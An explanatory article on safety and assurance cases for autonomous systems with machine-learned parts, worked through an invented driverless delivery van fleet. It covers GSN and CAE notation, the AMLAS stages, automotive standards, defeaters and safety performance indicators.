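# Assurance cases for autonomous systems and the use of operating records in their certification

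## What an assurance case is and why learned systems need one

An assurance case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system has a required property in a stated setting. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on the automatic review of such cases, treats safety, security and reliability cases as types of assurance case. A safety case's main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Developers now write them for driverless vehicles and other machines whose software learned part of its behaviour from data.

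An assurance case applies to a specific setting. One widely used standard for drawing such arguments as diagrams defines a case as an argument that the system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment" (quoted in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, 2025). A van that is safe at 25 mph on suburban streets may be dangerous on a motorway, so a case made for suburban streets does not show that the van is safe on a motorway.

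An assurance case is also not a guarantee. In its guide *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes assurance as grounds for confidence and tells developers to look for evidence against their system as well as for it. Dstl says developers who find no evidence against it probably have not looked hard enough.

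### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a company runs driverless delivery vans in one city and says that they have fewer than one injury crash per million miles. That statement is a claim, because it is either true or false and someone could dispute it. Evidence is information that shows a claim is true, such as a test report or a crash log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

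Claims usually form a hierarchy. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), an earlier guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the example of a top claim that a reactor can safely restart with its graphite in its present condition and run for a set number of years. The claims beneath it make vague words such as "safe" and "condition" precise. The van company might start from "the vans are acceptably safe for deliveries in this city", define "acceptably safe" as no more than one injury crash per million miles, and then add lower claims that the vans detect people in the road, brake in time, and stay on streets they can handle. The lower claims should together amount to the claim above them. Here they do not, because all of them could be true while a van injures someone by dropping its load, so the company has to add a claim about cargo.

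ONR notes that people use the word "argument" to mean either the whole chain of lower claims or the reason why a particular set of lower claims, or a particular piece of evidence, is enough to support a claim. The second sense matters more for learned systems. Suppose the vans' software found nearly every pedestrian in a set of test images. That result supports a claim about the city's streets only if the images resemble those streets in light, clothing, crowding and many other ways, and a critic will probably question the resemblance before the test score.

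### From checking rules to judging arguments

For most of the history of industrial safety, regulators checked whether companies followed rules. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in northern England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) contrasts that law with the response to two chemical accidents of the 1970s, the explosion at Flixborough in England and the toxic release at Seveso in Italy. British regulations of 1984 required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to prepare a safety case showing that they had identified their major hazards and had adequate controls. Cullen explains the change by arguing that major accidents often come from several factors coinciding, and the same combination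 is unlikely to recur. A rule written in response to one accident may therefore do little to prevent others.

*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) illustrates the difference in style with two British factory rules. One forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. The other required secure fencing around every dangerous part of a machine and left the employer to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Cullen acknowledged that with specific rules, people know what to do and an inspector can easily spot a breach. But specific rules also go out of date, and they can make the people who run the plant feel less responsible.

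Safety cases take the second style further, since the operator must also persuade someone. The requirement began in the nuclear industry, and *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces it to the licensing law that followed the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. On the recommendation of Cullen, who led the inquiry, work could not lawfully go ahead until the regulator had accepted the operator's safety case. Railways adopted the method in 1994, after serious accidents and while privatisation was splitting one national railway among many companies. The British defence ministry added it to its main safety standard in 1996. In these regimes the organisation that creates the risk usually writes the case, because it knows the plant best. An independent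 regulator or assessor then challenges the analysis and, in Wilkinson's account, visits the site to check whether the controls work.

Safety cases have spread across industries, but Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through them works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted the method because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. Airliners, which were certified without safety cases, have extremely low accident rates.

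The method can also fail badly. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who had reviewed the loss, wrote that the original manufacturers took four years to produce the document, that the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or poorly controlled. He called the result "paper safety". He still regards safety cases as invaluable, provided that their owners keep them short, write them in-house and maintain them. Similarly, ONR, the nuclear regulator, announced a single simpler guide in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*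 (2026), meant to help operators return to "practical, operational documents".

### Why a learned component breaks the older route

Approval of ordinary safety-critical software depends on tracing between requirements and code. Engineers write down what the system must do, break each requirement into smaller ones and write code for the smallest. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to the lines that implement it, and any line back to the requirement that justifies it. Aviation software standards rely heavily on this method. In the delivery vans, it works well for a rule such as "do not move while a cargo door is open".

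Engineers teach a system to recognise pedestrians by collecting labelled images instead of writing a comparable rule. A training procedure then adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels closely enough. The result is a learned component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Dstl observes that the training data "partially expresses requirements", and the rest of the requirement may not exist anywhere. If the images contain hardly any people in wheelchairs, the component may miss wheelchair users, and a reviewer who reads every specification and every line of code will find no mistake.

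*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that tracing from requirements to implementation fails at the training process and the weights, which replace source code but are not specified in any requirements document. The paper quotes a European report on neural networks in aviation, which found that the link between requirements and implementation "is statistical rather than deterministic". It also attributes the problem to the tendency of networks to give different outputs for the same input, which is less convincing because a network with fixed weights ordinarily gives the same output each time. The problem is that nobody can identify the requirement that produced the output, or infer from one tested image what the network will do with a slightly different one.

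Security certification faces the same problem. A security claim about a product is typically a list, for example of encryption methods and key sizes, which a tester checks item by item. *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations fail, points out that a learned function has no such list, that its version changes whenever its weights do, and that people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. One of those failures is distribution shift, in which the conditions of use come to differ from those in the training data. For example, if a new kind of electric scooter becomes popular in the vans' city, the software may misjudge its speed, and the vans become less safe even though nobody has changed the code.

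One response is to write requirements for the data. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) offers engineers a model for identifying these requirements and comparing candidate datasets against them, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) proposes testable obligations for the sources, freshness and quality of data. Good data makes good behaviour more likely, but it does not show that the system has behaved well. The second paper also reports that the usual techniques for specifying and validating requirements work poorly for machine learning, and that their replacements have had little evaluation so far.

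An assurance case lets the developer argue from other evidence, although it does not repair the broken trace. The developer can do this because a regulator who sets a goal leaves the developer to show how the system meets it. Methods such as AMLAS, a published procedure for assuring machine-learned components, give that argument a standard structure. The developer can combine dataset reviews, tests, limits on where the system operates and results from the road. Dstl warns that these pieces of evidence fit together less well than they do for traditional software, so the reasoning that connects them needs more scrutiny.

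### Where the vans may drive, and who approves them

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate, such as roads, weather, speeds or airspace. For the delivery vans, it might be the mapped streets of one city with speed limits up to 35 mph, by day or night, in dry weather or rain, but not in fog, snow or ice. Narrowing the ODD makes the safety argument easier, but it also makes the vans less useful.

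An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within the system's operational design domain (ODD), without a supervising driver. Software that steers and brakes while a person watches the road is driver assistance, and its assurance case can assume that person will catch some errors. The vans have no supervising driver, so their case must also cover what happens at the edge of the ODD, for instance whether a van that meets fog stops in a safe place.

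Countries differ in when an authority examines a safety case. The European Union and Japan use type approval, in which an authority must approve a design before the maker may sell it. A 2026 United Nations regulation makes the safety case for an ADS part of that process. The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that the vehicle complies with the safety standards and the authority acts afterwards, by investigating defects and seeking recalls. The authority there may not read the safety case until something goes wrong.

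### The operating record

Once the vans are at work, they produce an operating record, which is time-ordered data on events, distance or hours, conditions and software version. The miles in it are the exposure, the amount of operation over which the company counts events. Five invented days of fleet-wide totals might look like this.

| Date | Miles | Weather | Software version | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
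| 3 March | 4,120 | Dry | 4.1 | None |
| 4 March | 3,980 | Light rain | 4.1 | Hard braking for a cyclist, no contact |
| 5 March | 4,205 | Dry | 4.2 | None |
| 6 March | 2,310 | Heavy rain | 4.2 | Van struck a parked car, no injury |
| 7 March | 3,890 | Fog until 10:00 | 4.2 | None |

The most obvious use of the record is to find out how often harm occurs. The vans drove 18,505 miles in these five days and injured nobody. That is very little evidence for judging a claim about a million miles, which would take the fleet about nine months to drive at this pace.

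The company can also check whether the rate is changing. The vans covered 8,100 miles under version 4.1 without hitting anything, then hit a parked car during 10,405 miles under version 4.2. The new software may be worse, but the collision happened on the only day of heavy rain in these rows, so the company cannot use them to separate the effect of the software from that of the weather. Without the weather column, an engineer might not have thought of the rain.

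The assumptions in the case must also still hold, and the row that raises doubt about this is 7 March, when nothing happened and an engineer who counted only crashes would have seen no problem. If vans drove any of that day's miles before ten in the morning, they drove in fog, which the ODD excludes. The case assumed they would avoid those conditions, and the company had gathered no evidence about driving in them.

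### Evidence before approval and evidence in service

Before approval, a developer can draw on evidence of how the team built the system and on tests of the product itself, which Dstl calls process-based and product-based assurance. The developer chooses the test conditions, which is especially useful for rare dangers. A simulator can send a child running out from between parked cars a thousand times without putting anyone at risk. Choosing the conditions also limits the tests to situations that someone thought to include.

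In service, the vans face whatever situations arise in the city, so the operating record can expose a mistaken assumption that no test would have revealed, though it may take an injury to do so. The record also arrives late, because the vans have no driverless miles when the company first asks to run them without safety drivers. After a major software update, it is unclear how far the older miles still count.

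A good record is not enough on its own either. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not merely because aircraft stay in the air during tests. The paper argues that the safety cases developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write rely too heavily on tests of the finished system. It describes the safety case as a document maintained from the start of development until the system's retirement. ONR likewise expected a case to consist mostly of intentions at the concept stage, to gain evidence by the time of operation, and to change again when equipment fails or understanding improves.

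The Nimrod's owners had in-service evidence of the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, but according to Haddon-Cave the leaks caused no alarm. People had come to regard them as normal, and the safety case that the manufacturers finished in 2005 missed the risk.

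## Writing the argument for a system with learned parts

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and readers can easily overlook a missing step, so engineers usually also draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of engineers, maintains the notation's definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has fewer kinds of element and relies more on the accompanying text.

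### The vans' case in two notations

GSN gives each part of an argument its own shape, so that a reader can tell a claim from an assumption at a glance.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | In the vans' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The vans are acceptably safe for deliveries in this city |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | The scope of a claim or the meaning of its words | The ODD; "acceptably safe" means fewer than one injury crash per million miles |
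| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower goals support a higher one | Argue from what the van sees, what stops it, how the fleet has performed and whether that will last |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the case accepts without support | The brakes, steering and cargo doors meet their own safety cases |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a strategy or claim is reasonable | The software replaces the driver, so the argument concentrates on driving |
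| Solution | Circle | A pointer to evidence | The report of the perception tests |

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, summarises the usual way to build such a diagram, which Tim Kelly devised at York. The writer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy, records what the strategy takes for granted, and writes the lower claims that the strategy calls for. The writer then repeats these steps for each lower claim until evidence can support it directly. For the vans, the first round produces four lower goals:

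- The learned perception software meets its safety requirements.
- A simpler monitor stops the van safely when it leaves its ODD or when its equipment fails.
- The fleet's rate of injury crashes so far is below one per million miles.
- The assumptions behind the other claims still hold in service.

The company needs the other claims even though the one about the crash rate looks almost the same as the top goal. The record covers past driving, and the top goal is about the vans' next trips, so the company needs the claim about assumptions to apply the record to those trips. When the company first applies, it has no driverless record, so the argument depends mostly on the claims about perception and the monitor.

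Hawkins recommends keeping the argument about risk separate from the reasons for trusting it. Each claim in the risk argument should concern something that plays a direct part in causing or preventing a hazard, such as "the detector finds stop signs". A claim like "the people who labelled the images had proper training" goes in a confidence argument, which the writer attaches to the risk argument at a marked point. Cases that mix the two become long and rambling, and readers lose track of the hazards.

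A CAE diagram contains only claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. In their argument templates for autonomous systems, written for Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) restrict the arguments to five kinds of step. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when the company replaces "acceptably safe" with a crash rate. Decomposition divides a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, as when the company tests one van and draws a conclusion about another of the same build. Calculation derives a value, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test or a review.

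Each step can also have a side-claim, which states why the step is legitimate. When the company divides its top claim into four, the side-claim is that the four together are enough to support it. A critic might challenge this by pointing out that a remote operator could send a van down a closed road, which neither the perception claim nor the monitor claim covers. CAE treats the side-claim as a claim that somebody has to support, whereas in GSN the company would probably put it in a justification, which a hurried reader may take for background.

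### Taking a stop-sign detector through AMLAS

The perception claim is difficult to support because nobody wrote rules for what the software should detect. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from York, divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the developer uses that stage's documents to fill in a GSN pattern, which is an argument template. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to software that finds stop signs in video.

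| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | Main claim of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; the same descriptions | Machine-learning requirements for performance and robustness; results of validating them | The model meets these requirements, and they capture the component's safety requirements |
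| 3. Data | Machine-learning requirements | Data requirements and their justification; separate development, internal test and verification data; a log; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Machine-learning requirements; development and internal test data | A chosen model; a development log; internal test results | The way the team developed the model is sufficient |
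| 5. Verification | The model; its requirements; verification data | Verification results; a justification of the verification data | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers did not use |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system and environment; the hardware specification | A log of assumptions; a validation report; integration tests and their results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the system |

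The vans also have to stop at stop signs, so the company can follow the same example. Scoping begins with the whole van. Suppose the vans pass 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles, one missed sign in a hundred leads to an injury crash, and the company lets missed signs account for a tenth of the crashes its bound allows. It can then accept ten missed signs per million miles, or one missed for every 50,000 passed.

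The camera records each sign in many video frames, so the requirement on the detector applies to individual frames. Paterson and colleagues require their detector to find any stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

A detector that misses a sign in 5% of frames can still meet a target of missing no more than one sign in 50,000. A van at 35 mph that takes half a second to react and then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 69 metres to stop. That leaves 11 metres, or seven frames at ten frames a second, in which to detect the sign. Suppose the van brakes if it detects the sign in at least three of those frames. (It shouldn't brake on a single detection, because a false-alarm rate of 1% per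 frame could produce a false sign every ten seconds.) If misses in separate frames are independent, the chance of two or fewer detections in seven frames is about one in 166,000.

The second stage turns these requirements into measures engineers can use to train and test a model. An object detector draws a box around each sign in an image, and engineers score the box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The developer must then show that a detector with this score also meets the original requirements, which are stated in frames and metres.

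The score must also hold as conditions vary. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. That makes 1,728 combinations, and they require images of every combination that can occur. The van company still needs images in fog even though its ODD excludes fog, because a van that meets fog will be driving in it until it detects the fog and stops.

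At the data stage, the developer checks relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In the York example, the images come from Germany and the vehicle will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. Random checks test whether the labellers drew their boxes properly. The team merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the data, and adds synthetic heavy-rain images to make the data more complete, because real ones are scarce. The developer then has to show that the detector responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain.

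Training a sign detector produces many candidate models. Some miss fewer signs and others raise fewer false alarms, and the developers record in a log which balance they chose and why. Verification should be independent of the developers, and its data should include a disproportionate number of hard cases, such as hidden signs in poor light. A score on such data helps find weaknesses, but it does not estimate how often the detector will fail on ordinary streets. Mathematical proofs can show that sufficiently small changes to an image will not change the detector's output, but they do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

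The vans' computers may then run a compressed version of the model, with less precise weights than the version that passed verification, so the company repeats the verification tests on the vans' hardware. It also records the conditions that the argument depends on, such as the type of camera and the expected kinds of image, and monitors them for changes.

### Joining the detector's case to the van's

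The main claim of the scoping stage fits directly under the van's perception goal, beside similar claims for the components that detect pedestrians, vehicles and lanes. Paterson and colleagues attach to it the explicit assumption that the engineers who analysed the whole system gave the component the right safety requirements. AMLAS cannot test that assumption. If the invented figure of one crash per hundred missed signs should have been one in ten, the detector could pass every stage and the vans would still be too dangerous. York publishes separate guidance for the whole system, and Paterson and colleagues say developers need to combine AMLAS with guidance of that kind.

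Findings about a component also have to feed back into the system's case. When a team applied AMLAS to software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard that the designers had not foreseen. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to reopen its hazard analysis, which is part of the system's case.

The monitor has a separate claim because engineers can build it from ordinary rules and trace each rule to a requirement. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues divide a safety monitor into an environment guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, and add recovery actions for when a guard detects a problem. On a van, the environment guard might measure visibility and check the van's position on the map, the health guard might check for a dirty camera or a frozen computer, and the behaviour guard might reject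 any planned path that crosses a kerb. The recovery action would usually be to pull over.

Such a monitor makes the case depend less on the learned component, but it cannot catch every mistake. A van that fails to detect a leaf-covered stop sign on a clear day, with a clean camera and a legal path, does not trigger any of the three guards. The guards may also fail together with the component they check, for example if the visibility sensor and the camera share a window that mists over. If vans did drive in fog on 7 March, the company already has evidence against its claim about the monitor.

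### What the automotive standards require of the case

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It requires a safety case that uses development documents to argue that the vehicle system meets its safety goals. For the vans, the safety case would cover what happens when a camera cable breaks. The standard assumes that engineers specify software before they write it, and Paterson and colleagues cite an assessment which recommended that the standard explicitly address the machine-learning lifecycle.

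ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that a system causes when nothing has broken, either because the design is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. A typical example is a detector that misses a sign covered by leaves. The developer has to look for conditions that could lead to such harm, including ones nobody has yet thought of, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

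ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies both approaches to AI components in road vehicles. It requires an assurance argument for the AI component itself, with evidence about its safety requirements, data, design, testing and monitoring in use. Much of this matches AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues say has supported guidance for the automotive industry.

The third edition of UL 4600 (2023) covers the complete vehicle when no human supervises the driving. It requires a safety case with explicit claims, arguments and evidence, an independent assessment, and safety performance indicators tied to the claims. It also lists many topics that the case must address or give a reason for omitting. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of the trend towards setting objectives and letting the developer choose how to meet them. None of the four documents sets an acceptable rate of injury crashes, so the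 company must itself defend its figure of one per million miles.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for objections

A company could follow AMLAS and all four standards and still write a one-sided case. Assurance 2.0 is meant to prevent this. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want a case to be "indefeasible", which means that its writers have examined every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision.

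Bloomfield and Rushby also want every step to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be true. Hawkins, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, treats most safety arguments as inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that if the lower claims make the higher one only probable, either the step is a fallacy or a claim is missing. For the vans, a good score on test images implies good performance in the city only if the images resemble the city's streets in every way that affects the detector. Nobody can prove that extra claim, but writing it down lets a reviewer see where the doubt is and question it.

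Assurance 2.0 suits ordinary software better than learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, and their paper is mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. The van company can include a probability in its claim about the detector and argue deductively from that claim, but it may still be unable to explain why the detector misses a particular sign.

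A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. Some defeaters rebut a claim by giving a reason to think it false, and others undercut it by showing that its support is inadequate. For example, a video of a van driving through a stop sign would rebut the claim that the vans always detect stop signs. Finding that all the test images were taken in winter, when bare trees are less likely to hide signs, would undercut the claim.

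*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to handle an objection to an assurance case. A reviewer can begin with a vague doubt and attach it to any part of the diagram. The claim it affects then counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. These claims do not count as false, since a bad argument for a claim does not show that the claim is wrong. Someone must then investigate the objection. If it is correct, the people who wrote the case have to change it and perhaps the system. If it is mistaken, they refute it with an argument and keep the exchange on file.

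The people writing the case may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, say that a finished case may contain no other unrefuted defeaters. The risk from each residual doubt must be below a threshold, and so must the total risk from all of them, because ten minor doubts may be tolerable where a hundred are not.

### A defeater against the perception claim

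The company calculated that a van would miss one stop sign in 166,000, but it assumed that misses in separate frames are independent. A reviewer therefore attaches this defeater to the perception claim: "The detector may miss the same sign in every frame." This is plausible because a branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, a detector that misses 5% of frames would miss one sign in twenty completely, which is 2,500 times the company's limit. The mean average precision would not show this because it averages over the whole test set.

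The company regroups its test results by sign and finds that, of the 2,000 signs in the verification data, the detector missed 30 in nearly every frame, mostly because leaves hid them. The verification data deliberately contain many hidden signs, so the proportion missed this way on the road is probably lower than 1.5%. But the limit is 0.002%, and the company cannot argue that the difference in data explains a gap that large. The reviewer was right, and the perception claim is unsupported.

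The company decides to change the van rather than retrain the detector. Training on more pictures of signs partly hidden by leaves might help, but the company would then need to test the detector on an enormous number of signs to show that it misses fewer than one in 50,000. Instead, engineers map every stop sign in the city, and the vans stop at each mapped sign whether or not the camera sees it. The company rewrites the perception claim to cover the camera and the map together, and adds a claim that the map is accurate.

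The reviewer responds with another defeater, that the city may put up a sign after the survey. The company finds that 2 in every 10,000 signs the vans pass are newer than the map. If the detector misses 1.5% of those, a van will miss about 3 signs per million for this reason, against a limit of 20. The company records this as a residual doubt. It should still check temporary signs at roadworks, which are always new and may stand behind parked lorries, because the 1.5% figure came from permanent signs.

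This exchange might take place inside the company or with an outside assessor. Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect assessors to rebuild the argument. Assessors can raise their own defeaters, commission independent analyses and read the defeaters the developer has already answered. An assessor who wonders about overgrown signs would find that the file already contains the question, the test results and the change to the van.

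Real cases need many of these exchanges. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases. The diagram for one of these cases, which covers an adaptive cruise control system, has 317 elements, and such a system does far less than a driverless van. Generating objections now takes little effort, but people still have to decide which ones matter.

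Records of these decisions are often poor. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that teams handle defeaters ad hoc and document them inconsistently. It proposes a standard card that records who raised a defeater, why, which version of the system it concerns, how the team dealt with it and what should prompt the team to revisit it. For the vans, the card on overgrown signs should include the map version, since the answer depends on it.

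### Whether a safety case encourages bias

The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. A writer who begins with "the vans are acceptably safe" already has a conclusion to defend. Leveson (2016), the best-known critic of the safety-case approach, notes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that certification regimes differ greatly in how they reach a decision and what evidence they require. Hawkins summarises her objections to safety cases as confirmation bias, writing the case only after the system is finished, and treating it as paperwork. These problems reinforce each other, because a team that has already built its product has strong reasons not to find a flaw in it.

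The loss of the Nimrod is the usual example. According to an executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They used a long operating record as a reason not to examine the aircraft closely. Haddon-Cave also criticised "self-fulfilling" cases written to give the desired answer, oversized GSN charts, and audits that checked the process of producing a case but not its content, according to the list of failings reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

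Haddon-Cave nevertheless concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Hawkins takes this as support for doing safety cases better. In his method, the writers treat every claim as a proposal to test, and they look for reasons each level of the argument might be wrong before they write the next. The method answers the criticism directly and resembles the use of defeaters, but Hawkins illustrates it with a simplified insulin pump and does not compare it with other ways of writing a case.

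Other defenders doubt that safety cases are especially prone to bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) responded to a summary of Leveson's view by asking why the engineers who approve civil aviation designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says that some companies present the same material for the same equipment in both kinds of regime, and that its writer sees no systematic difference in how assessors treat it. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that a company seeking approval will be tempted to favour its own product whatever form the paperwork takes.

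Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are sympathetic to safety cases, accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection, but they reject the claim that people only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying research has shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias. If Hobbs is right, asking authors to be more objective will not be enough, and someone with no stake in the product should also look for defeaters.

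There is little empirical evidence to settle the dispute, and Habli and colleagues say the same is true of most safety activities. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that researchers knew little even about what safety experts thought of the method. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that examined 12 attempts to calculate confidence in an argument and got implausible results from all of them. Teams have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, wildfire alerts and the treatment of sepsis, which shows that it can be used on real problems, but Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how effective it is. Their open questions include how to set precise safety requirements for a learned component and how to check that the evidence remains valid in service.

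## Choosing what to record and tying it to claims

A company can check a claim in service only when its records would look different if the claim were false. "The vans are acceptably safe" fails this test until the company turns it into a crash rate and decides which crashes count and how to measure the miles. The claim about the perception software needs more work, because most of a detector's mistakes go unnoticed. For each claim, the company has to choose a quantity, find data for it, and decide what value would make it doubt the claim.

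UL 4600, the standard for driverless vehicles, calls a measurement tied to a safety claim a safety performance indicator (SPI). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric with a threshold and a link to a particular claim in the safety case. Its values must be measured, not derived from theory. How smoothly a car corners is an ordinary performance metric, because it matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. The share of objects that one camera misses is more closely related to safety, but it becomes an SPI only when someone works out what share the rest of the vehicle can tolerate and which claim would fail above that limit.

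At any moment an SPI is either true or false. Koopman and Kane treat a claim as false if its SPI is false. A true SPI supports the claim but does not prove it, since the claim may be failing in a way that the metric does not detect. Some failures also cannot be detected from a single vehicle's history. If a company allows for one incident of some type in 100 million kilometres, an incident in one vehicle may be the one the company expected, and only the whole fleet's history can show whether there are too many.

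### One indicator for each of the vans' claims

The van company might start with these four SPIs.

| Claim | Metric | Highest acceptable value |
|---|---|---|
| The perception software meets its safety requirements | Share of mapped stop signs that the camera misses, each month | 1.5% |
| The monitor stops the van safely when it leaves its ODD or its equipment fails | Times a van drove on for more than a minute afterwards | 0 |
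| The rate of injury crashes so far is below one per million miles | Injury crashes in each successive million miles | 3 |
| The assumptions behind the other claims still hold | Stop signs missing from the map, per 10,000 passed, each month | 4 |

The first SPI counts the mapped stop signs that the camera misses. The vans stop at mapped signs anyway, so the company can count these misses without any van running a stop sign. At about 3,700 miles a day and 500 signs per 1,000 miles, the fleet passes about 55,000 signs a month, enough to estimate a rate near 1%. The fourth SPI counts signs that the camera finds but the map lacks. If both SPIs reached their thresholds, the vans would miss about 6 signs per million, below the limit of 20, so the company would have time to act.

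For the second SPI, the company should compare the vans' routes with visibility readings from a source outside the vans, such as the local airport. Otherwise, a van with a broken visibility sensor would record clear conditions while driving through fog.

The crash SPI is the weakest of the four, although it is the closest to what people care about. If the true rate were exactly the claimed one injury crash per million miles, about 2% of million-mile blocks would reach the threshold of four crashes, so a breach would be hard to dismiss as bad luck. But a fleet with twice the claimed rate would breach the threshold in only about one block in seven, and each block takes nine months to drive.

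UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm after it happens, from leading indicators, which are meant to warn of it beforehand. It does not let a developer rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the harm later counted, because a leading indicator is useful only if it actually predicts harm.

### Deriving monitors from possible challenges

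The company chose those SPIs by judgement. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) think most developers either do this or monitor whatever data they already have. They propose working from the safety case instead. Before launch, engineers go through the claims, evidence and context in the argument and ask what could happen in service to undermine each one. They write each answer as a challenge claim, which is a defeater that has not come true yet, and note what evidence would show that it has come true. They then decide what to monitor, how to judge the results and what value should trigger a response.

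In their example, an object detector has passed its tests, and the challenge is that it performs worse on the road. The monitor counts missed pedestrians across the fleet, and the trigger is a rate per 1,000 miles that exceeds the test result by 10%. Other triggers include camera images outside the range of the test images, an unapproved software version, and a camera that nobody has calibrated for more than six months. Some of this information comes from maintenance records and change reports, not sensors. For the vans, working through the argument this way would probably show that the perception tests apply only to the computers the company tested, so the workshop has to report any replacement, a requirement that crash statistics would not have suggested.

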